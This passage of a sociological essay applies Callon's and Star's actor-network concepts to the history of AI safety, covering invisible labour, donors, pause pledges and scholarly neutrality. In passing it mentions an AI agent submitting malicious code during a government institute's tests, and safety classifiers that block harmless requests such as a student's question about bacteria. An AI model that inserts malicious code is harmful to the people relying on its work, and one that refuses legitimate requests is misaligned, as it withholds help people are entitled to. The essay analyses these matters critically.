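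Star's story is a criticism of accounts like Callon's. A standard that works smoothly for most people can create extra work for others, which an observer who follows the person building the network will not see. She calls this a managerial or entrepreneurial model, in which the executive, or a scientist such as Louis Pasteur, gets the credit and the secretaries, wives and laboratory technicians are left out. She notes that sociologists know how to describe translation from the scientist's point of view, less well from the technician's, and hardly at all from the janitor's. She also reports the complaint that actor-network theory describes a warlike order from the victors' side.

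That complaint is only partly fair to Callon, because the researchers in his study lose, and he wrote the sentence about silencing those in whose name one speaks that Star uses to open one of her sections. But no fisherman in his essay gives a reason for the Christmas Eve raid. Callon himself attributes it to the temptation of a miraculous catch, and supports this with an aphorism from the economist John Maynard Keynes.

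Accounts of AI safety that follow donors, founders and ministers have the same weakness. They leave little room for the people who label training data, or for the maintainer who rejected an agent's malicious code during the British institute's tests. Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons closely parallel Star's onion example. The classifiers sometimes block harmless requests. A large laboratory can ask for an exemption, much as the dieters in Star's example became numerous enough to get a salad bar. A student with an innocent question about bacteria may have to reword it or go elsewhere, and anyone who looks only at what the company gave up will miss that trouble.

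Adding a few such people to the story would not satisfy Star. She warns against attaching extra perspectives to a model that remains essentially single, and she wants the analysis to begin with people who belong to several worlds at once. In AI safety, it would start with the student, who might be grateful for the classifier and annoyed by it on the same afternoon. A drawback of her approach here is that people who suffer from a refusal can describe it, but nobody can come forward as the victim of an attack that a safeguard prevented. An account built on experience will therefore tend to record the harms of a successful precaution more fully than its benefits.

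### Moments are not stages

Callon warns that the four moments overlap, but he also calls them phases and stages and says that each marks a progression in the negotiations. His wording is partly why it is easy to misread them as successive steps.

AI safety did not go through Callon's four moments in order. Within a few weeks, the 2015 letter defined a problem, gave researchers a respectable way to take an interest in it, collected their signatures and produced a list of names that could represent the field. DeepMind's founders had already made an ethics board a condition of their company's sale, so they had accepted a role before the advocates offered one to everybody else. In 2023, when the field already had famous spokespersons, the Future of Life Institute redefined the problem as the need for a pause.

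Treating the four moments as a ladder also encourages bad predictions. Someone who thinks a company has "reached" enrolment by publishing a safety framework may expect its conduct to follow. Anthropic kept its 2025 safeguards but withdrew its pledge to pause, so it had become more committed in one respect and less in another. An observer who dates the evidence for each moment separately can record both changes without deciding which stage the company has reached.

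### What agnosticism leaves out

Callon refused to call the researchers' belief in anchorage an illusion or an error of judgement. He held that whether the larvae anchored could only be determined at the end of the course the researchers followed. He could wait for that result because collectors come up every season. For the danger that most concerns AI safety, the question might be settled only by the catastrophe itself. Nobody will be left to record that the advocates were right if their worst fear is correct, and they may never have to admit it if they are mistaken.

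The four moments can therefore show who persuaded whom, how, and what was sacrificed in the process, but not whether the danger is real. People easily confuse these questions. Some readers conclude that the idea is false when critics point out that rich donors promoted it, and others conclude that it is true when advocates point out that hundreds of experts signed a statement, but neither conclusion follows. Similarly, neither the delegates' agreement nor the later raid on the reserve showed whether *Pecten maximus* anchors.

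Agnosticism helps guard against giving social explanations for only one side's beliefs. Leydesdorff recalls a 1983 study in which Michael Mulkay and colleagues found that scientists attribute beliefs they accept to impersonal criteria and beliefs they reject to social circumstances. Both habits appear in disputes about AI. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation traced concern about extinction to donors, and Bostrom traced indifference about extinction to careers and vested interests. Both may be right about the influences they describe. But a sociologist who examines the money behind one opinion and the evidence behind the other has taken a side, even without saying so.

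Some scholars in Callon's tradition have doubts about staying neutral. Star quotes Joan Fujimura, a sociologist of science, who accepted much of what Callon and Latour said but wanted "to take sides, to take stands". Daniel López-Gómez's opening chapter of *The Routledge Companion to Actor-Network Theory* (2020) is titled "What if ANT wouldn't pursue agnosticism but care?" Care or taking sides might affect whom a sociologist listens to first, but neither would establish whether an AI system is dangerous.

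The limit matters most to people who have to act. The European Commission can now order a model off the market, and an official considering such an order cannot remain agnostic about what the model does. A history of who enrolled whom may help her judge how far to trust a company's report. She needs test results, incident reports and the technical arguments about them to judge the danger itself, and she has to weigh the faults in that evidence too.
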